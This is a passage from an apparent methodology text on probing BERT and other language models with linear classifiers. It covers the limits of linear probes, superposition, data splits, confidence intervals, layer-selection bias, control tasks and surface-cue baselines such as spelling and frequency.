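A nonlinear probe can separate the diagonal corners of the square, which makes its successes harder to interpret. If a layer has one direction for place names and another for long words, a small neural network could use them to learn an artificial category made up of long place names and short words that aren't places. Its success would show that the vector contained both features and that the probe had combined them. A linear probe can't combine them in this way, so if it succeeds, it is more likely that the model's own layers had already computed the category.

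Pimentel and colleagues reply that a weak probe can also mislead, because it can miss information that a better probe would find. The WIKI-PSE results give this some support, since the nonlinear probe always beat logistic regression. Pimentel and colleagues also reject control tasks, partly because these penalise a probe for memorising. For a word list, though, we know in advance how much information the vector contains. We still need to measure how that information is arranged, and a simple probe is better suited to that.

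When a linear probe fails, the network may still represent the same information linearly, but in terms that don't match the probe's labels. In one well-known example, a network was trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did badly at telling whether each square was empty, black or white, while nonlinear probes did well. The researcher Neel Nanda then relabelled the squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and linear probes worked. A square is black if it is the current player's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move, which is the diagonal pattern again.

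Word lists carry the same risk. A low linear score may mean that the researcher's category groups words differently from the categories the model uses. A different list could then score well. Training a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one helps detect this, though with 280 words the nonlinear probe may overfit and also fail.

### When concepts outnumber dimensions

A linear probe can also fail when the researcher has chosen exactly the right concept. Many researchers assume that a model stores each concept as a direction and adds up the directions of whatever concepts apply:

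h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Suppose a model's activation vector h is a sum of concept directions aᵢ, each multiplied by zᵢ, how strongly concept i applies. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires that a weighted sum of the numbers in h recover each zᵢ. Linear representation guarantees linear accessibility if there are no more concepts than dimensions and the concept directions are linearly independent. But a model with 768 dimensions presumably needs many more than 768 concepts. Storing more concepts than dimensions is called superposition, and the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

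In an invented example, three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions: (1, 0) for place, (−0.5, 0.87) for person and (−0.5, −0.87) for company. A word counts as a place if its place strength is above 0.5.

| Word | Place | Person | Company | Vector | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | place |
| Washington | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.87) | place |
| Amazon | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | place |
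| harbour | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | (0.4, 0) | other |

The three places form a triangle with "harbour" inside it, so any line that has all three on one side has "harbour" on that side too, and no linear probe can classify all four words correctly. The place strength can still be fully recovered if at most two concepts apply to any word. Each vector then lies along one of the three concept directions or between two of them. Its position shows which concepts apply, and their strengths follow by simple arithmetic. This procedure is nonlinear because it has to identify the right pair of concepts before calculating their strengths.

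In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers routinely confuse linear representation with linear accessibility. They use the bounds of Garg and colleagues to show how much the two can differ. With a million concepts, of which 100 apply at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to how large a model must be. They also depend heavily on how many concepts apply at once. With only 10, the same formulas give about 115 and 500 dimensions, both below BERT's 768. A word fed in alone may well involve fewer concepts than a word in a long passage. The bounds also assume that a probe must work for every concept in every combination, which is far more than a place probe needs to do.

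In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others, so a concept might appear with one other concept throughout training and with a different one in the test. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes averaged about 83% on the new combinations. Sparse coding, a nonlinear method that looks for a small set of concepts whose directions add up to the vector, reached 92%, or about 97% when it was given the true directions.

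The difference nearly vanished on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where linear probes averaged 95.6% across eight text-classification datasets and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. None of those datasets holds out particular combinations, so the test couldn't reveal the failure seen in the simulations. For now, superposition is a good reason not to conclude from a low linear score that a concept is absent, but there is little direct evidence of how often it hides a concept in practice.

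### The weight vector and the concept's direction

Training a linear probe finds a weight vector w that separates the classes despite everything else that varies. Even when the probe works well, w may differ from BERT's direction for places, which is the direction in which a vector changes when the concept applies.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use probes for true and false statements to explain how the direction a probe learns can differ from the direction that represents the concept. An invented example with the same structure has a place direction of (1, 0) and a frequency direction of (1, 1). Each word's vector is the sum of the place direction, multiplied by +1 for places and −1 for other words, and the frequency direction, multiplied by +2 for common words and −2 for rare words.

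| Word | Vector | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| London (common place) | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Tuvalu (rare place) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| table (common, other) | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| gusset (rare, other) | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The mean of the places is (1, 0) and the mean of the others is (−1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), points along the place direction. As a classifier, it gets only two of the four words right, no better than chance, because it uses only the first number, which is positive for "table" and negative for "Tuvalu". Logistic regression with a weak penalty finds w proportional to (1, −1), which gets all four right because its dot product with the frequency direction, (1, 1), is zero. But (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the place direction. It equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the vector for "table" would move that vector toward places and also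 toward rarer words.

Garg and colleagues prove that the best probe for a concept can work even when it is almost perpendicular to that concept's direction, although this requires some of the vectors to be long. The probe must still be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts.

Marks and Tegmark show that correcting the difference of means for how vectors vary within each class gives the same direction as logistic regression, given unlimited data and classes that vary in the same way. They used the corrected version to classify statements like those in the training set, and the plain difference as their candidate for the concept's direction. In most of their comparisons, shifting a model's hidden vectors along the plain difference changed its answers more than shifting them along the logistic-regression weights did.

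In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means and the direction from a linear classifier with a known true direction in image networks. For example, they added a timestamp to some medical photos and took the change in each photo's vector as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to the true direction at every layer they tested, but the classifier was better at separating photos with the timestamp from photos without it. The classifier's direction also depended on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the individual numbers in the vectors. Multiplying one number by 1,000 in every vector makes the concept's direction longer along that axis but makes the classifier's weight there smaller.

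Nobody can repeat this check exactly with words, because there is no copy of "Toronto" that differs only in not being a place. The difference of means recovers the place direction in the example only because each class contains one common and one rare word. With "London" as the only place and "gusset" as the only other word, the difference of means is (6, 4), which is twice the place direction plus four times the frequency direction. Logistic regression would find the same direction. Neither method can separate a concept from something that always accompanies it in the lists.

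## Training, validation and test words

The place-name probe can fit its 280 training words whatever their labels, so the evidence has to come from the 60 test words. These provide good evidence only if they were not used to build the probe. The researcher therefore uses the validation words to choose both the layer and the penalty λ, and scores the test words once, after making every other choice.

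This rule is easy to break without noticing. A researcher who sees a disappointing test score, changes λ and tries again has turned the test words into validation words. The same is true of a researcher who looks through the misclassified test words and drops "Rose" because it is ambiguous, which should have been done before training.

Test words can also influence the probe through rescaling. Researchers often rescale each of the 768 numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for information about later events in a story, avoids this influence by calculating the means and standard deviations from the training data alone and applying the same rescaling to the validation and test data. Each probe then uses whichever of five values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, does best on the validation data, and the average validation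 score determines the layer. Ties go to the larger λ and to the earlier layer. On a short list of 60 validation words, accuracy changes in steps of 1.7 percentage points, so several layers may well tie, and a rule fixed in advance stops the researcher from picking the one that suits the argument.

Sixty validation words are a small sample for choosing a probe's settings, and setting them aside leaves fewer words for training. He and colleagues avoid a fixed validation set by dividing the training words into three parts. They fit the probe on two parts, score it on the third, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. After choosing among three penalty strengths this way, they refit the probe on all the training words and score it once on the test words.

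### How precise is 54 out of 60?

The 60 test words are a sample of the words that the researcher could have tested, so the 90% is an estimate. A Wilson interval shows how uncertain it is. For an observed accuracy a on n words, the interval is

(a + z²/2n ± z √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a = 0.9 and n = 60, it runs from about 80% to 95%. These are the true accuracies under which 54 correct answers would not be surprising. The more familiar formula, a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n), gives 82% to 98% here, but it works badly for short lists and high scores. For 59 correct answers out of 60, its upper end is above 100%.

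The interval is even wider for each class on its own. The probe found 28 of the 30 place names, which gives an interval of 79% to 98%.

Small differences in accuracy between probes therefore mean little. Suppose that, on the same test words, the probe at layer 8 classifies 54 correctly and the probe at layer 5 classifies 51. The difference comes only from words that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. There might be seven of these, five that only layer 8 gets right and two that only layer 5 gets right. If each were equally likely to favor either probe, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time, so the gap of 5 percentage points is no reason to prefer layer 8.

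Testing on more words narrows the interval. The researcher could rotate the test set as well, so that each of the 400 words is tested once. If the probes classify 360 of the 400 correctly, the interval is about 87% to 93%. This interval is only approximate, because probes from different rounds share most of their training words.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of training words, and a different 280 words would have produced a different probe. The formula also assumes that the test words are independent, but a probe tends to get related words right or wrong together. If a list contains 30 Norwegian towns, a probe that fails on one of them may fail on most. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compares how well different vectors predict the locations of places, and accounts for this dependence by resampling whole countries to compute its intervals.

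### Picking the best of 13 layers

Which layer gets the highest validation score depends partly on luck. Suppose that BERT's vectors contained no information about places that a linear probe could use, so that the probe at every layer performed at chance. Each would classify 30 of the 60 validation words correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 words. If the 13 scores were independent, the highest would average 36.5 words, or 61%. Trying five values of λ at each layer gives 65 scores, and if these were independent, the highest would average about 65%. Luck also raises the highest score when the probes are accurate. If all 13 layers had a true accuracy of 90%, the highest of 13 independent scores would average about 96%.

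Real layers are far from independent because each one mostly adjusts the vector it receives from the layer before. Neighbouring layers therefore hold similar vectors, and their probes tend to fail on the same words. An easy set of validation words raises all the scores together, so the gain from picking the highest score comes only from chance differences between layers. If every pair of layers has scores with correlation ρ, the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent scores. At ρ = 0.9, the best of 13 guessing probes would average about 53% instead of 61%.

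The remedy is to choose the layer using the validation words and report that layer's score on the test words. Researchers often plot the test accuracy of every layer and report the highest, which brings the bias back. Two recent papers measured the size of this bias and got very different results.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes 12 layers of each model and uses different words in each data split. The highest test score exceeded the score of a layer chosen on validation data by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of the brain's electrical activity, the excess averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer scored better than the model's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but worse when it was chosen on validation data. In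 11 comparisons, an intermediate layer kept its advantage when chosen on validation data. The bias depends on how noisy the scores are and how similar the layers are, so there is no standard amount to subtract.

Which layer performs best is also uncertain. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a model's hidden vectors to predict whether the code it is about to write will be correct. Over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, inner validation selected layer 30 in 16 cases, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and other layers in the rest. A single split would not have shown how close the other layers were.

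### What counts as a new word

So far the test words have simply been words outside the training set. But "dogs" is hardly a new word to a probe trained on "dog", and "dog" in another sentence is less new still. The split determines how far a test item is from anything in training. For a probe that detects animals, the main options, from least to most strict, are:

| Split by | Example of a test item | What a good score shows |
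|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | "dog" in a new sentence, after "dog" in other sentences | The probe works in new contexts for words it was trained on |
| Word type | "dogs", after "dog" | The probe works for new word forms |
| Lemma | "wolf", after "dog" and "cat" | The probe works for new words |
| Subcategory | "salmon", after mammals and birds only | The probe works for new kinds of animal |

To split by occurrence, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, labels each word in them and shuffles the results before dividing them into sets. The same words then appear in both training and test sets, so the probe can score well by memorising each word's label. This split is suitable for testing whether a vector shows what a word means in a particular sentence. If "Toronto" is sometimes a place and sometimes a team, the probe can't tell which is meant from the word alone.

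A word-disjoint split prevents the same word from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it can still put "Dog" in training and "dog" in testing. A version of BERT that ignores case gives both the same vector, so the probe is tested on a vector it was trained on. A lemma-grouped split puts "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" in the same set, so it is better for showing that a category is linearly readable.

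### The vocabulary split in research on word pairs

Researchers learned from work on word pairs to keep training and test words separate. Several groups had trained classifiers on static embeddings to judge whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". The input was the two words' vectors, either joined end to end or subtracted. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) suspected that the classifiers were learning about individual words rather than the relation between them. If "animal" is the second word in many positive pairs, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal". They called this lexical memorisation.

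To measure memorisation, one study trained classifiers on only the identity of the second word in each pair, without its vector, so they could do nothing but memorise. On BLESS, the largest of five datasets, this approach reached an F1 of 0.960 under a random split, and adding features of the words' contexts did not improve the score. On the other four datasets, those features raised F1 by between 0.068 and 0.164.

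Levy and colleagues then randomly divided the vocabulary into training words and test words. They kept only pairs whose words were both in the same set, which removed about half of each dataset. On BLESS, the best F1 from word vectors fell from 0.960 to 0.665. Some of this drop may come from having less training data, so it isn't a pure measure of memorisation.

The new split stopped the classifiers from memorising words, but they still didn't learn the relation. A classifier that used only the vector of the second word scored 0.637 on BLESS, close to the best result, and came within 0.05 of the best on four of the five datasets. It had learned to recognise words that tend to name categories, including words outside its training set. Levy and colleagues confirmed this with mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal". Across datasets and methods, classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at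 about 0.94 times the rate for true pairs.

For a linear classifier on the joined vectors x and y, the reason is visible in the formula:

score = u·x + v·y + b

The word "animal" adds the same amount, v·y, to the score whether the first word is "cat" or "banana". No term depends on both words, so the classifier can't detect whether they match.

*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova et al., 2015) repeated the vocabulary split with a wider range of relations, such as singular and plural or whole and part. It also added random word pairs to the test set, up to five times as many as the real ones. Even with this split, classifiers trained only on real relations accepted many of the random pairs, and their precision fell quickly as the number of random pairs grew. When the training data also included false pairs, made by reversing real pairs or swapping in a second word from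 another pair, precision fell only slightly, but the classifiers missed many more of the true pairs.

Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, used a method that avoids discarding half the data for pairs such as "Mumbai" and "city". They divided the test pairs into 83 small groups. For each group, they removed from the training and validation data every pair that shared a name or a category word with that group. This kept about 90% of the training data on average. They credit the method to Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014).

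A word-list probe classifies one word at a time, so a word-disjoint split discards no data. But the outcome for word pairs suggests a remaining risk. When the split stops a classifier from memorising words, the classifier may instead learn something else that is easier than the intended concept.

### How much do variants of a word inflate the score?

He and colleagues measured the difference between a split by word type and one close to a split by lemma. Their probes read the rows of Pythia's output matrix, which do not vary with context, rather than its hidden vectors, so the results are not direct evidence about intermediate layers. However, the experiment has the same form as a word-list probe, with 35 WordNet categories as the lists.

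Pythia's vocabulary has many near-duplicates. "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" can each be a token, and the first two can also have versions that begin with a space. He et al. first assigned each token separately to training or testing, with two-thirds for training. Of the 3,249 positive test tokens, 1,199 (37%) had a variant in the training set. They then repeated the experiment with all variants of a word in the same set.

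In the smallest model, Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy over the 35 categories fell from 0.874 to 0.841 at the end of training. This drop of 0.033 is modest given the 37% overlap, presumably because the probes would have classified most of the overlapping tokens correctly anyway. But if accuracy on the negatives stayed the same, the share of positives that the probes found fell by about 6.6 percentage points. In Pythia-1B, the median balanced accuracy fell by 0.060.

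The inflation appeared only late in training. With four other random divisions, the typical category's score in Pythia-160M fell by about 0.04 at the final checkpoint but by no more than 0.005 at steps 256 and 512. At those steps, the vectors for "dog" and "Dog" may not yet have been similar enough for training on one to help the probe classify the other.

WordNet's "noun.relation" category had 24 usable tokens from only 14 lemmas, and under the grouped split its balanced accuracy fell to chance level (0.500) at every checkpoint. He and colleagues conclude that its earlier success came entirely from having variants of the same lemma on both sides of the split. The test had only about eight positive tokens, so it could easily miss a weak signal, but it gives no evidence that the category is linearly readable.

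He and colleagues grouped tokens by lower-case spelling, which is a little looser than a full lemma-grouped split because it joins "Dog" to "dog" but not to "dogs". They also didn't include plurals among the variants they added to the positives. Unless WordNet has a separate entry for "dogs", then, "dogs" counted as a negative, and the animal probe was trained to classify "dog" as an animal but not "dogs". This may have lowered the scores under both splits.

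They also ran three controls on Pythia-160M, all under the original split, to see whether superficial properties could explain the results:

- A metadata-only probe received no vectors. Its input was each token's frequency in a sample of text, its length, the length of its vector, whether it began with a space, and its broad type, such as lower-case letters or digits. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 onwards the median score of the real probes was higher.
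- The matched-random control replaced each category with random tokens that had similar metadata. A high score here would mean that a probe can separate almost any set of tokens of that kind.
- The shuffled-label control kept the tokens but shuffled the labels among those with similar metadata.

He et al. repeated the matched-random and shuffled-label controls 20 times for each category. By step 512 of training, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1000 all 35 did. At the end of training, the median category scored 0.272 above the median threshold.

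Those 35 include "noun.relation", which passed both of these controls but fell to 0.500 when its variants were kept together. The controls couldn't have revealed this problem, because a random set of tokens seldom contains both "dog" and "Dog", and shuffling the labels separates such pairs. Variants therefore helped the control probes much less than the real ones. He and colleagues didn't rerun the controls under the grouped split, but they compared the new scores with the old thresholds. From step 1000 onwards, 34 of the 35 categories were still above them.

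### Holding out a whole subcategory

A lemma-grouped split still tests the probe on kinds of words that appear in the training set. If the training places include German towns, Canadian cities and French villages, so will the test places. BERT might represent each of these kinds separately, with no general direction for places. The probe could then add up the separate directions and score well on any random split. Removing every German place from training and then testing on German places would show whether the probe can classify them without having learned the German direction.

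In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. A probe could predict locations well even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn from the training data where each country lies. So they held out each country in turn, training probes on all the others and testing them on the missing one. For each place, the error is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones.

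For the largest model they tested, Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from training. For places in New York City, leaving out a whole borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents location itself. Leaving out a type of place, such as natural landmarks, raised the error less, from 0.113 to 0.147.

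Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, using the same place names with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Under random splits, R² for the various vectors was between 0.48 and 0.89. With a continent missing, it was negative for all of them, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every place on that continent the continent's average location. This is compatible with the result for held-out countries, because a continent leaves a much larger gap than a country, and R² drops sharply when a map has the right layout but is in the wrong position.

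A yes-or-no place probe has an easier task, since it doesn't have to predict the location of a continent left out of training. The researcher with 200 place names could hold out the rivers, then the islands, then the African countries, training a new probe each time. A low score on one group could mean either that BERT has no direction shared by all places or that the remaining training words were too similar for the probe to find it. If the probe scores low only on rivers, it may have learned to detect settlements.

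The strictest option is to hold out entire categories. This works for questions that apply to any category, such as whether two things are of the same kind, but not for a single place probe, which would have no positive examples left to train on. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, built three tasks of the first type from a hierarchy of 446 concepts. They used 11 of the broadest concepts, including person, language and organisation, and everything below them for training and validation. They kept another 12, including place, food and disease, for testing.

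They then reshuffled the data so that the same concepts could appear in training and testing. These are the accuracies of linear probes on BERT-base, in percent:

| Task | Chance | Separate concepts | Shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the thing most similar in kind from 21 candidates | 4.8 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Judge whether a statement about a concept is true | 50.0 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Choose the concept that best fits a name in a sentence | 27.7 | 34.3 | 46.5 |

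Sharing concepts raised every score, by 2.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Some of the gain may not come from training on the same concepts, because reshuffling also changed the test questions, and places and diseases may be harder than people and languages. When Peng and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights, sharing concepts raised accuracy on the similarity task from 27.3% to 63.4%. The linear probe, which has far fewer adjustable parameters, rose only from 16.1% to 20.0%.

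When the training and test concepts were separate, the linear probes sometimes did worse than a method that needed no training. Peng and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave each answer, and with this method BERT scored 20.3% on the similarity task and 37.6% on the sentence task. They suggest that the probes had learned shallow patterns in the training concepts that didn't carry over to the new ones.

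*COPEN* applies its probes only to the final-layer vector of the start-of-text marker, which has to represent the whole input. The probes' low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe could do on the vectors of the words themselves.

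## Memorised words, spelling, frequency and related categories

When the same words occur in both training and test data, the place-name probe may simply have memorised their labels. If it still scores 90% after a lemma-grouped split, it has learned something that carries over to new words, but this could be the typical spelling of place names, their frequency, or just that they are names.

### Control tasks and selectivity

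In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe's input vectors came from ELMo, a contextual model slightly older than BERT.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word type and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about the grammar or meaning of "dog" points to that tag, so a probe can only get it right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

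selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here are their results in percent. In the last two rows, the probe compressed each vector to 10 numbers before predicting a tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, compressed | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, compressed | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

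The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The ordinary nonlinear probe is 92.8% accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent grammar. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Compressing the probes barely reduces their accuracy on real tags, which suggests that the full-sized probes had far more capacity than the task required.

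Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no adjustable weights. It returns the tag that each word had in training, and the most common tag for any new word. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since people also memorise words when they learn a language. Their third objection is that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag.

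The lookup table shows that control accuracy measures how well a probe can store labels for individual words, not how complex the probe is. Whether storing labels is a fault depends on the claim the probe is meant to support. A probe that has stored the label "place" for Toronto will classify Toronto correctly, but this is no evidence that the model groups places together.

Another objection is that control accuracy, the probe's accuracy on random labels, depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, with a copy that had all its weights reset at random. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the reset copy for a linear probe, and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear one. A probe has to tell words apart to memorise their labels, and the trained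 model's vectors evidently made that easier.

Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe. They trained a prefix, a series of artificial input vectors placed before the text, which steers GPT-2 into producing the tag itself. The prefix was the worst of the three methods on selectivity and the best on the reset copy, although both tests are meant to measure whether a method does the tagging itself. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. It tagged 94.3% of words correctly with the trained model but only 13.1% with the reset one, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag.

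This matters whenever researchers use selectivity to rank models or layers. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, compared seven BERT-style models on six languages by selectivity, and AfroLM had the highest part-of-speech selectivity in four of the languages. A model can rank higher because its vectors make grammar easier to read, or because they make individual words harder to identify. Reporting both accuracies shows which of these happened.

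### Seen and unseen words

Rosa and colleagues (2020) also measured memorisation, but with the real labels, in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*. They studied part-of-speech tagging in a model that translates Czech into English. They randomly split the training sentences into two halves and trained the probe on the first. In the test sentences, they then compared the probe's accuracy on words that had occurred only in the first half (seen) and words that had occurred only in the second (unseen). Because the split was random, the two groups should be equally difficult, so any gap in accuracy comes from memorisation.

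They probed the model's static input embeddings and the contextual vectors that its encoder produces from them. These are the accuracies of a linear probe in percent, averaged over ten random splits:

| Vectors | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 |
| Static | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Contextual | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 |
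| Contextual | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |

With a nonlinear probe, the gap for contextual vectors was still at most 4.4 points. A probe can memorise the label for each word's static embedding because that embedding never changes. Contextual vectors for the same word vary, which makes the labels harder to memorise.

A word-list probe is more like the first row than the last, because it is trained on only a few hundred words, and a word fed in alone has one vector per layer, even in BERT.

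The method seldom tests ordinary nouns and verbs, and it never tests words like "the", as Rosa and colleagues acknowledge. A word qualifies only if every training sentence containing it falls in the unseen half, so a word that occurs in ten sentences has about one chance in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) of qualifying. The selection also depends on the amount of text. With 30,000 sentences, only quite rare words stay within one half, so some of the fall from 24.1 to 5.4 may come from a change in the words tested.

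### Random labels and the word-disjoint split

Control tasks are still part of the standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how research on models' internal mechanisms bears on AI safety, puts control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research. But for a word list with a word-disjoint split, a control task is uninformative, and a short derivation shows why.

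Let c(v) be the random label of word v, decided by a coin toss. The fitted probe f depends only on the training words and their labels. For a test word u, which is not among them, the probe's answer is already settled when the coin for u is tossed. So

P(f(h_u) = c(u)) = 1/2

This holds for every layer, every penalty and every kind of probe, including a neural network of any size. The expected control accuracy is 50%, and therefore

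selectivity = accuracy − 50%

According to Hewitt and Liang, control accuracy can be no higher than the share of test occurrences whose word type appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. A word-disjoint split makes that share zero, which leaves only chance accuracy. The place-name probe therefore has an expected selectivity of 40 points, which is its 90% accuracy minus the 50% expected by chance, and this adds no information to the accuracy figure.

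Running the control task anyway makes the estimate slightly worse, because we subtract a noisy measurement instead of the known baseline of 50%. On 60 test words, the accuracy of a single control run has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so it could easily be 42% or 58%. Control tasks are useful when the same words appear in training and test, as they do when a researcher labels running text and splits it by occurrence.

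Random labels don't carry over to new words because they follow no pattern. But a category can follow a pattern unrelated to meaning, such as "words that end in a letter from the first half of the alphabet". A probe could classify new words by this pattern if their vectors encode spelling.

### Spelling, length and frequency

A transformer receives each token as a number in the vocabulary, not as letters, but it can still learn about spelling during training. On the forum LessWrong, MW and JB describe experiments with the input embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model that has a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. They took the 46,893 tokens that consist only of letters and trained 26 linear probes, one for each possible first letter.

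The predicted first letter of a token was the letter whose probe weights had the highest cosine similarity with the token's vector. This was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when GPT-J was prompted for the first letter. Other linear probes predicted, with varying success, a token's length and whether it contained a given letter, began with a capital or ended in "ing".

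MW and JB scored the first-letter probes on the whole set of tokens, apparently including those used for training, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. But memorisation can't explain them entirely. Each probe has 4,097 parameters for more than eleven times as many tokens, and by Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe of that size can fit almost none of the possible labellings of that many tokens.

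The evidence from other work is less clear. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier failed to extract characters from token embeddings, so the experiment used a nonlinear one, tested on a random tenth of the tokens. Its probes had to predict the letter at a given position, which is presumably harder for the fifth letter than for the first. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) describes a small network that spells held-out tokens letter by letter from their embeddings, and concludes that language models learn spelling implicitly. The embeddings therefore contain spelling information, but how much of it a linear probe can read seems to depend on the model and on the letters being probed.

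A probe trained on a word list may learn the words' first letters or endings instead of the category. Many English place names end in "-land", "-ton" or "-burg", many words for feelings end in "-ness", and many verb forms end in "-ing" or "-ed". A probe that has learned these endings will correctly classify a fair number of new members of the category. Keeping the training and test words separate doesn't prevent this, because a test word such as "Scotland" can share its ending with training words such as "Finland" and "Iceland".

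The number of wordpieces in a word is another cue. At layer 0 of BERT, the vector of each wordpiece includes a vector for its position, so averaging the pieces of a word also averages their position vectors. A word with one piece receives p₁, the vector for the first position after the start marker, while a word with two pieces receives (p₁ + p₂)/2. The two differ by (p₂ − p₁)/2 whatever the words mean, and a linear probe can detect this difference. If the place names come from an atlas and the other words from a list of common vocabulary, many more of the place names will be split into several pieces.

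They will also be rarer, and frequency is a separate cue. Barez and colleagues use frequency as their example of a spurious correlation, since it is related to part of speech. A verb probe could gain some accuracy from frequency without any information about grammar.

### Baselines for the cheap explanations

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the cues alone. For place names, the inputs could be the word's last two letters, whether it begins with a capital, its length, its number of wordpieces and the logarithm of its frequency. He and colleagues' metadata-only probe for Pythia was a baseline of this kind, but its inputs did not include word endings.

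Suppose, again with invented figures, that this baseline classifies 45 of the 60 test words correctly, or 75%, against 90% for the probe on BERT's vectors. The vectors evidently contain something useful beyond the cues. But the BERT probe may have classified the same 45 words by their meaning or by their spelling. Since the two scores are compatible with either, they don't justify attributing 75 points to spelling and frequency and 15 to geography.

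Words are more informative when the cue and the category disagree. "Cotton" and "button" end like "Boston" but are not places, while "Peru" and "Cairo" are places with no typical ending. A probe that relies on endings will get these wrong. Researchers can instead choose negatives that match the place names in capitalisation, length and frequency, so that the surface baseline falls to about 50%. This takes more work than drawing random words, but it leaves far fewer alternative explanations for the probe's accuracy.

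Static embeddings are a stronger baseline because they also encode meaning. If word2vec also reaches 90%, the score shows that the category is readable from BERT, but not that BERT's layers contributed anything. Pimentel and colleagues made this comparison for parts of speech. The English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probes left 0.23 bits unexplained with BERT, 0.39 with static fastText vectors, and 0.64 with vectors that started at random and learned only from the probe's training data. Word identity alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the uncertainty.

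That last baseline would be useless for a word list with a word-disjoint split, since a new word's random vector would never have been trained. FastText would still work, but it isn't a pure baseline for meaning because it builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling.

Researchers also probe untrained copies of the model to see how much of the score depends on what the model learned. Li and colleagues did this for names of people, places, dates and the like. Their linear probe scored 87.8% on trained GPT-2 and 29.8% on the untrained copy, while always choosing the most common class scored 15.9%. Aduah and Meyer chose the same baseline for names because it is hard to assign random labels by word type when a name can span several words. In all six languages, probes scored higher on every layer of every trained model than on its untrained copy.

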